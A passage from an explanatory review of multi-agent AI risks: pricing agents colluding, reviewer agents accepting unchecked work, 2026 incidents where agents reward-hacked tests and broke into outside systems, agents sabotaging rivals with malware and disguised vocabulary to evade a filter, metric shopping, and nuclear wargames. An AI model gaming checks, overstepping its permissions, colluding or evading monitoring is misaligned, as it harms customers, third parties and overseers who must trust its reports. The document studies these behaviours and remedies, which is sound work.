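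A more direct test looks for rewards and punishments. The experimenter makes one seller cut its price for a round, then checks whether its rivals cut theirs in response, whether the first seller loses more from this than it gained by its own cut, and whether prices then recover. Q-learning programs punish price cuts and then return to the high price.

Fish and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary play by fitting the equation

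*pₜ = constant + γ × pₜ₋₁ + δ × rₜ₋₁*

where *p* is the agent's price and *r* is its rival's. A positive δ means that the agent follows its rival up or down, and a positive γ means that the change lasts for several rounds. With the first prompt, γ was 0.48 and δ was 0.10. With the second, they were 0.28 and 0.02. The prompt that produced higher prices therefore also produced stronger and longer-lasting responses, as a theory of reward and punishment predicts.

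But these responses look too mild to deter undercutting. If one seller cuts its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first prompt cuts its own by about 1 cent in the next round, half a cent in the one after, and so on. Suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and one drops to $1.70 for a single round. The seller that cut gains about $2.80 in profit, from $32.70 to $35.50, and loses only about $1.10 to the rival's later cuts. The estimate is an average over mostly ordinary price changes, so a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response.

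Lee's results also suggest that retaliation is rare. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers each cut their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. After round 30, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. An agent that believes a price war is coming may keep its price high even if its rival would never start one, which would fit both the weak responses and the effect of Fish and colleagues' inserted sentences. There is strong evidence that some LLM agents reach supracompetitive prices, but much weaker evidence that actual punishment keeps those prices up.

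A model's stated reasoning is also not enough to establish collusion, as *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine models.

Collusion can also take forms that a price test would miss. Lee describes earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents sold two products and divided the market, again without exchanging messages. Each agent withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, so part of the division may have been ordinary specialisation.

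### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but its effect varies widely between studies. In Keppo and colleagues' study, this instruction cut the average price set by patient GPT-5-mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04. At that price a firm would earn almost nothing, so it would have little reason to use such a prompt. When one seller couldn't see its rival's prices, the same instruction brought the average to $1.44, close to the competitive price.

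The instruction had less effect in Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. A warning in the prompt reduced supracompetitive pricing but didn't eliminate it. *Institutional AI* tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. There, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion at all, according to Lee's summary. The studies used different models, wording and markets, so they don't show what determines whether an agent complies.

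Sanctions can make collusion less profitable. *Institutional AI* found that external enforcement did reduce collusion, with 90 runs each for enforcement, the ban and no rules. Garra deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits, following the economist Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels. A fixed fine is the same however much a cartel overcharges, while damages grow with the overcharge. In the three-seller example, suppose a court makes each seller repay three times its overcharge above cost. That comes to 540 per round at a price of 16, but only 180 at a price of 12. If the chance of having to pay is at least one in three, the expected damages cancel the whole gain from colluding.

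With this rule, sellers using the first prompt charged close to the competitive price, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. A real regulator would have to detect the overcharge before imposing damages, whereas in the experiment it could be calculated from the demand formula.

Garra's strongest remedy was to add a third seller that set its prices at random. The other two then charged less than the competitive price for a market with such a seller. To copy this, a regulator would need someone to run a business without trying to maximise its profit. Even without a remedy, pricing above the competitive level was a smaller problem than in the GPT-4 experiments. In about a quarter of the runs with the first prompt, and most of those with the second, prices were no higher than the competitive price.

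Market rules could also limit what sellers know about one another. Experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues suggest that this lowers prices, but a shop can't easily hide its prices from rivals while showing them to customers. Rules against sharing private data, such as completed sales, are more practical. Online marketplaces could also steer customers towards cheaper sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite research showing that this can break up collusion between Q-learning pricing algorithms, but that research didn't study language models.

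### The missing agreement

Lee notes that competition law generally looks for an agreement. In Anthropic's game, a court could at least read the messages about the price floors. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments left no comparable evidence, because each set its own price after looking at information any competitor could see.

The firms using the agents may not intend to collude either. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it will form a cartel with other sellers and is firmly told that it won't. Several merchants could rely on such an assurance in good faith and still end up overcharging their customers. But good faith may not be a full defence. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the criminal antitrust section of the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs someone who understands how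 its pricing technology works.

Authorities can avoid some of the difficulty by acting against the exchange of information instead of the prices. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, restricted the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues' results support this, but that approach wouldn't cover agents that reach high prices by watching public listings.

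A rule against high prices themselves would cover them, but enforcing it would require a reliable estimate of the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price because they wrote the demand formula, while a regulator would have to infer it from a market where costs and tastes keep changing. Deciding whom to hold responsible would also be hard. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini led prices up, but DeepSeek charged slightly less and kept more of the profit, so a rule aimed at the price leader would penalize the seller that profited less.

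## Agents that help one another break a task's rules

Agents that help one another break a task's rules harm the person who set the task, whereas agents that fix prices earn more for their own users at customers' expense. For example, if a firm has two agents review each other's code and each approves the other's work without checking it, both agents finish with a good record, but the firm releases unchecked code.

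### Why two checkers stop checking

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had two agents check each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, the agents did separate tasks, such as looking for a bug in a piece of code, then exchanged messages and accepted or rejected each other's answers. The rules allowed an agent to accept an answer only if it had received its partner's complete work log. But the logs usually ran to thousands of characters and the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so they could follow the rule only by rejecting every answer.

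The reward favoured breaking the rule. Both agents gained 10 points for each verdict that matched the truth, whether or not the log had arrived. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a partner's answer is right with probability *p*, accepting it earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The model tested solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. Unlike a seller in a price cartel, neither agent can gain by defecting, because accepting earns more on average whatever the partner does.

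Shi and colleagues tested ten models and found that pairs of agents came to accept each other's work without the log in about 94% of runs. The agents rejected the work at first, learned afterwards that it had been correct, and gradually relaxed the rule. Some pairs agreed on this openly, while in others one agent first relaxed the rule in its private notes. Luo and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 agents that were still rejecting work. These agents accepted it in the next episode 97.2% of the time after writing a note that loosened the rule, but never after any other kind of note.

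Collusion here means only that both agents accepted, so the 94% can include pairs in which each agent reached the same conclusion separately. A sensible employee would also tell a human that the rule was impossible to satisfy, but the game gave the agents no way to do so. Still, the agents had clear instructions to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy".

Punishing agents for accepting bad work is an unreliable fix. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues show that rejecting without the log then pays more only when

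*λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)*

The penalty must be above 11 when partners are right 87% of the time and above 36 when they are right 95% of the time. Better agents need a larger penalty because accepting their work unchecked goes wrong less often.

### After the reward stops

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a shorter version of the game to find out what keeps the habit going. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite agents checked code until both had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono saved 15 of these histories for each model and resumed every one under different conditions. These are the percentages of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

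| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
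| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. Even GPT-6-Luna's drop from 83% to 56% after the notice could be due to chance. But the task matters. In a small test with database questions instead of code, GPT-6-Luna nearly stopped colluding after the same notice, doing so in only 1 of 25 episodes.

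The unexplained penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the log. Accepting then earned 10*p* − 10, which is at most zero, and rejecting earned 10(1 − *p*), which is at least zero. Rejecting was therefore at least as good as accepting, however reliable the partner was, but most pairs kept accepting. They had only four episodes to notice the change. An audit message that named the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna than on the other two models.

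Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every pair, but deleting only one part of it often didn't. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the past chat, whereas DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part Cahyono removed. Private notes had little effect at this stage, even though they predict when agents first break the rule. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

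These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Replacing one of the agents

Cahyono also wiped the memory of one agent in each pair. With the reward stopped, the experienced agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The agent whose memory was wiped never did, so messages from an experienced partner weren't enough to pass on the habit.

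When the reward continued, many pairs soon colluded again. In pairs with an experienced agent, both agents had accepted at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. With two new agents, this happened in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs that brought in a different model.

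The experienced agent may have done little to persuade its partner. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted 40% of the time beside an experienced agent and 31% of the time beside another newcomer, a difference that chance could explain. Pairs with an experienced agent colluded sooner mainly because that agent was already accepting. Only Gemini newcomers were clearly more willing to accept beside an experienced agent (49%) than beside another newcomer (22%).

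Further tests on GPT-6-Luna suggest that the agents had learned to read one rule more loosely, not to be loyal to a partner. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, colluding agents never lied in 60 answers, even though a truthful answer lost their partner 10 points. They also accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers when the partner had admitted the work might be wrong.

### Removing the cause, or training against it

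The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, then planted faults in one agent's work. Among agents that had colluded, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, and Gemini accepted it in 2 of 45. Agents with no memory never accepted it. The agents no longer had a reason to break this rule, so the result doesn't show how they would treat the next impossible one. A firm may also not know which rules its agents can't follow.

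Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B to keep to the rule while the log was missing. The agents saw the same rewards and feedback as before, but the training program scored their verdicts differently:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, verdict correct | +1 | +1 |
| Log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for every value of *p*, but an agent that always rejects still does worse than one that checks the log and accepts good work. On new sequences of tasks, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. A trained agent also resisted colluding when its partner was an untrained agent that accepted work without evidence.

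The method relies on software that can check whether the evidence arrived. The check is easy when the evidence is a log that must arrive complete, but harder when a reviewer has to decide which tests to run.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the usual safeguards and intended the agents to work separately. Many of them shared information through unintended channels instead, and a large group broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

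OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. A few agents refused to take part, but the researchers found none that tried to alert a human.

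OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work together through an official tool. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring was running on these tests.

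Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation of its origin rests on OpenAI's own analysis. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the records. Since that model had taken part in the incident, they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which agents had internet access and some safety filters were off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. One agent left public messages offering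 to work with others on the same test, and agents in later runs found and used what it had left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence on a hard task. An error in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't yet know how much the agents understood that their actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside these tests.

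### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Anderson concludes from these incidents that making each agent safe doesn't guarantee a safe group. Tests of single agents can miss the danger. For example, if each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a harmful shortcut by itself, a test of 100 separate agents would find no problem 82% of the time. Among 1,200 agents, at least one would find the shortcut 91% of the time, and if the agents could communicate, it could pass the shortcut to all the others.

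Because copies of a model tend to go wrong together, Anderson also recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from another family. More speculatively, Anderson suggests that groups that go wrong will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, since an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help. Anderson acknowledges that the OpenAI incident gives mixed support for this. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, but their goal was still to pass their tests.

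Anderson also raises the alternative that the group gathered agents that were already trying to cheat, and several figures support it. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched joined the discussion. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

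However, this better explains which agents joined the group than what they did afterwards. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. The other agents had probably been just as willing to cheat the day before, but now they had an attack to join. One agent objected that it had no permission to harm real systems, then continued when another agent told it to "GO". An agent that cared only about its own score would also have little reason to risk its task for the others.

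Contact between agents therefore seems to have changed both what they could do and what they chose to do. Measuring the size of this effect would require giving the same model the same tasks without contact. Vaid's controlled experiments on copied cheats make a large effect plausible. The AISI incident is weaker evidence of a group effect because one agent, through sustained effort, took most of the actions.

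Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training made its agents defer to one another, which could explain why contact had this effect. A subagent learns to treat another agent's message as an instruction, and it may keep doing so when the message comes from an unfamiliar agent. This fits the finding that 25 of the 100 agents joined the attack at least partly because another agent had given them a job or because they were dividing up the work.

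OpenAI's technical report also describes one training run in which serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply, while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. But training also reinforced this behaviour directly, so models may have learned to share answers because it helped them earn rewards, whether or not they had trained as subagents. Anderson would find that more worrying, since it would mean models can pick up the strategy from ordinary training on hard tasks. Comparing models that differ only in whether they had subagent training would help separate the explanations. Knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 would also help, and Anderson thinks it probably used similar training.

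The remedy depends on the cause. If agents cheat because their tasks are impossible, developers should reward them for stopping and reporting the problem. If contact with other agents makes them behave worse, developers should isolate them more strictly. If they defer too readily to other agents, developers should teach them to question those agents' orders. OpenAI is doing all three at once, which is a sensible precaution, but if the behaviour becomes rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

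## Conflict between agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also come into conflict when nobody has given them a hostile goal. Suppose one manager tells an agent to rewrite a company's Python program in Rust, and another manager, unaware of this, tells a second agent to rewrite it in Go. The company will run only one version, so at least one agent has to fail or stop.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) lists five common causes of conflict between agents: misaligned goals, competition for shared resources, incomplete information, divided authority and bad timing. The conflict between the two managers involves the first four.

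### How defence turns into attack

The fight might develop like this:

1. Agent A installs the Rust version on the company's server.
2. Agent B installs the Go version. Both programs need the same network port, so B stops the Rust one.
3. A finds its program stopped, assumes there was a fault, and adds a script that frees the port and restarts the program whenever it stops.
4. B's program now keeps going down. B finds A's script, takes it for an attack, and writes a script that kills the Rust program on sight.
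5. A discovers a script aimed specifically at its work and locks B out of the server.

Each agent has only tried to finish its job and keep its work running, but the other agent sees a series of attacks.

An agent that doesn't know about the other is especially likely to misread these moves. Suppose A's program has just stopped for the third time. Beforehand, A would have put the chance of a technical fault at 90%, of a colleague with different instructions at 8%, and of a saboteur at 2%. A fault would cause three such stoppages 1% of the time, and either a colleague or a saboteur would cause them 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a saboteur is now

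*0.02 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.9)*

or about 18%, and the chance of a colleague is 73%. But if it never occurs to A that a colleague might have different instructions, the same evidence puts the chance of a saboteur at 67%.

Even agents that understand each other may keep fighting because neither can trust the other to stop. Suppose that each agent gets 5 if both wait for a manager to choose between the versions. If one locks out the other while it waits, the first gets 8 and the second gets nothing. If both try to lock each other out, each gets 4 on average. Each agent therefore does better by trying to lock out the other, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. An agent's promise to wait gives its rival little assurance unless the agent can bind itself to it, for example by giving up its administrator rights.

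### Three agents and one program

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked from separate virtual machines. Each had to port the same Python program, on a fourth machine, to a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents' behaviour over four hours.

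All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and attacked the others' with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that a rival's script would leave it alone. Misunderstanding can explain the first few moves but not this plan, because the agent already knew it had a rival.

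Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs ended without a settlement.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or didn't settle, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

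Agents that made peace had recognised that the other agents were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these runs, they left apologies alongside the code, removed their malware, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

However, in some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force before it undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how much damage the agents did before they stopped.

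A similar conflict had already happened by accident inside Anthropic. The company's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes agents that were supposed to solve mathematics problems independently. Faulty software sometimes started them in the same working directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many killed the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves by using decoys and disguised names. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them for using certain keywords, so they switched to a "disguised vocabulary".

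These agents ran on the same model as the agents that later made peace in 98% of the migration runs. Their instructions didn't contradict each other, but unexpectedly sharing a workspace was enough to start a conflict. Anthropic found only one such incident when it monitored its internal traffic, but few of its agents may have been in situations where they could come into conflict.

### A contest that the users didn't choose

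In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best-performing version. Agreeing to a measurable test before they knew the result gave them a way out of the commitment problem. In the example Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up control of the program.

The Rust agent had expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". A user might have asked for Go because the company's programmers already know it, and a performance test would not measure that.

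At most one of the three instructions could succeed, so an agent that gave up after losing the contest wasn't necessarily serving its user badly. But the agents made a choice that belonged to the people who had given the instructions. Holding the contest was much better than continuing the sabotage, though it would have been better still to report the results and leave the decision to a human.

### Does capability bring restraint?

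Anthropic argues that a model's willingness to settle is separate from its other capabilities, because the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and because a more capable model can use force more quickly.

Its own results make this hard to accept as stated. Mythos 5, which Anthropic in June called its most capable model, made peace most often, and the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst. Anthropic also suggests that settling a conflict depends partly on foreseeing how others will react, which is itself a capability.

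The evidence better supports the narrower claim that capability helps agents end a conflict but doesn't stop them from using force first. Even this is uncertain, because the experiment compared only Claude models, and the newer ones may have had different alignment training as well as greater ability. Testing versions of one model that differ only in alignment training would help separate the two effects. In GT-HarmBench, which covered several developers' models, cooperation didn't consistently rise with capability.

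### Simulated military crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also studied escalation, by putting eight agents running on the same model in charge of eight rival fictional nations for 14 turns. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios.

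Their escalation score gives −2 points for a de-escalating action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. An agent that takes one action of each of the first three types in a turn therefore scores 14. In the neutral scenario, which began without an attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.2 to 26.0. No model's score fell significantly in any scenario, and all of the models built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

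GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, in about 7%. In one run, a GPT-3.5 agent launched a full nuclear attack on a neighbour because the neighbour had acquired nuclear weapons. All five models are obsolete, and some of the nations had conflicting goals even in the neutral scenario, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

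In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between two nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

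The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, which Payne numbered from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A limited nuclear strike was 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was 850. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not the numbers. The last three columns show how often each model reached a given level in its 14 appearances, with its game against itself counted twice:

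| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the range also includes the two steps at which a side only threatens a strategic attack, so the figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Models never chose any of the eight steps below zero, not even a symbolic concession. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

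The models also misread one another. Claude usually did what it announced at the lower levels, but 70% of its actions between levels 200 and 500 went further than announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", whereas Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. In another game, GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes.

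GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It reached 450 in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its appearances without one. A possible reason from game theory is that a player has less to fear from retaliation when the game is about to end. But Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, and those with deadlines included threats of annihilation and the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not have caused the difference.

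### What the crisis games can show

The rules of Payne's games favoured escalation. The side that escalated further usually gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so a compromise couldn't leave both better off. In a real crisis, both sides have a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war.

The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one, backing down would make allies defect, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that escalates under these instructions may simply be following them, so the fact that it made no concessions is weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis where restraint could succeed.

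Accidents also raised the totals. Each time a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps higher. At 10% per turn, a side that stays at that level for 15 turns has a 79% chance of at least one accident. A single step can turn a nuclear threat into a strike. The commentary *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* drew attention to this part of the design. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident replaced a less severe action.

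It is also unclear how well a model's behaviour in a role-play predicts its behaviour in real use. The prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and tolerant of risk, so an aggressive model may have been playing its part well. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This is good evidence that the differences between models come from the models themselves, but the overall level of escalation could still have come from the rules and similar pressure that all of them faced.

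*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide evidence about models but not about human leaders. It also suggests that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve far more than ways to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. Private discussions in which officials express doubts mostly go unpublished. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

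Payne's study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That supports the idea that models escalate too readily, although the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

The most useful result for deployment is that a model can look restrained in one scenario and escalate in another, so testing it in a single setting isn't enough. The migration experiment is better evidence about ordinary office agents than either crisis simulation, because its agents did a normal programming job on working machines and were not asked to play an aggressive character.

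### Preventing and ending a fight

Anthropic didn't test any remedies in its migration experiment, so the evidence for them comes mostly from other settings.

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agents about one another. In the Bayesian example, an agent that considers that a colleague might have different instructions lowers its estimated probability of a saboteur from 67% to 18%. The truces also suggest that this knowledge helps, since they came after agents understood why the others were interfering. Anthropic could test this directly by repeating the experiment with a sentence about the other agents in each prompt.

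But agents that know about others don't always show restraint. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a token budget, some GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent. Exchanging messages can even lead to worse outcomes when each agent wants the other to give way, as it did in GT-HarmBench's version of Chicken.

Giving agents a way to ask a human about conflicting instructions would let the right person decide, but only if the agents use it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models tasks with contradictory instructions. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the models followed the first one 72–95% of the time. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. This count relied on a keyword search, which may have missed some warnings,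 and the largest model had only 122 billion parameters. Still, many models seem to pick an instruction without mentioning the conflict, even when both instructions are in the same message.

More capable models don't reliably alert a human either, as Anderson notes of the OpenAI incident. In the migration experiment, many of the agents that resolved their conflict asked for a human, but often only after they had sabotaged one another. It would be safer for the server's software to detect when two agents keep replacing each other's work, pause both and alert their users, because that wouldn't depend on either agent's judgement.

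Priority rules have the strongest experimental support, since a known order of priority brought teams close to the best possible result in Paliskara and colleagues' merge queue experiment. Those agents were competing for machine time, but the same kind of rule could settle contradictory instructions by establishing whose instruction counts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes priority queues and caps on how much any agent can take for cases where wealthy users' agents monopolise a scarce resource, but it doesn't measure how well either works.

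If the work can be divided, giving each part an owner can keep agents from interfering with each other, as it did in some of the swarms that built a game for Anthropic. A program that has to be in one language can't be divided this way, so someone has to own the whole program. The owner also needs actual control over it. One Mythos Preview agent in the migration experiment noted that it had enough rights on the shared machine to remove the others' access. If only the owner's agent could install a new version, the others would have to ask it to.

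Punishing lockouts could also help. In the earlier example, suppose a manager discovers a lockout with probability *r* and takes the job away from the agent responsible. Locking out a waiting rival then earns 8(1 − *r*) on average, which is less than the 5 from waiting when *r* is above 3/8. However, an agent that expects its rival to attack may still attack first. Mediators and contracts that bind the agents in advance can give them less reason to expect an attack, as they did in the social dilemmas studied by Tewolde and colleagues.

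All these rules are easiest to apply inside one company, which controls the server and can decide whose instruction comes first. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* notes that traditional conflict-resolution methods often assume central control or perfect information. Agents from different firms usually have neither, so their users would have to agree on the rules, and on someone to enforce them, before the agents interact.
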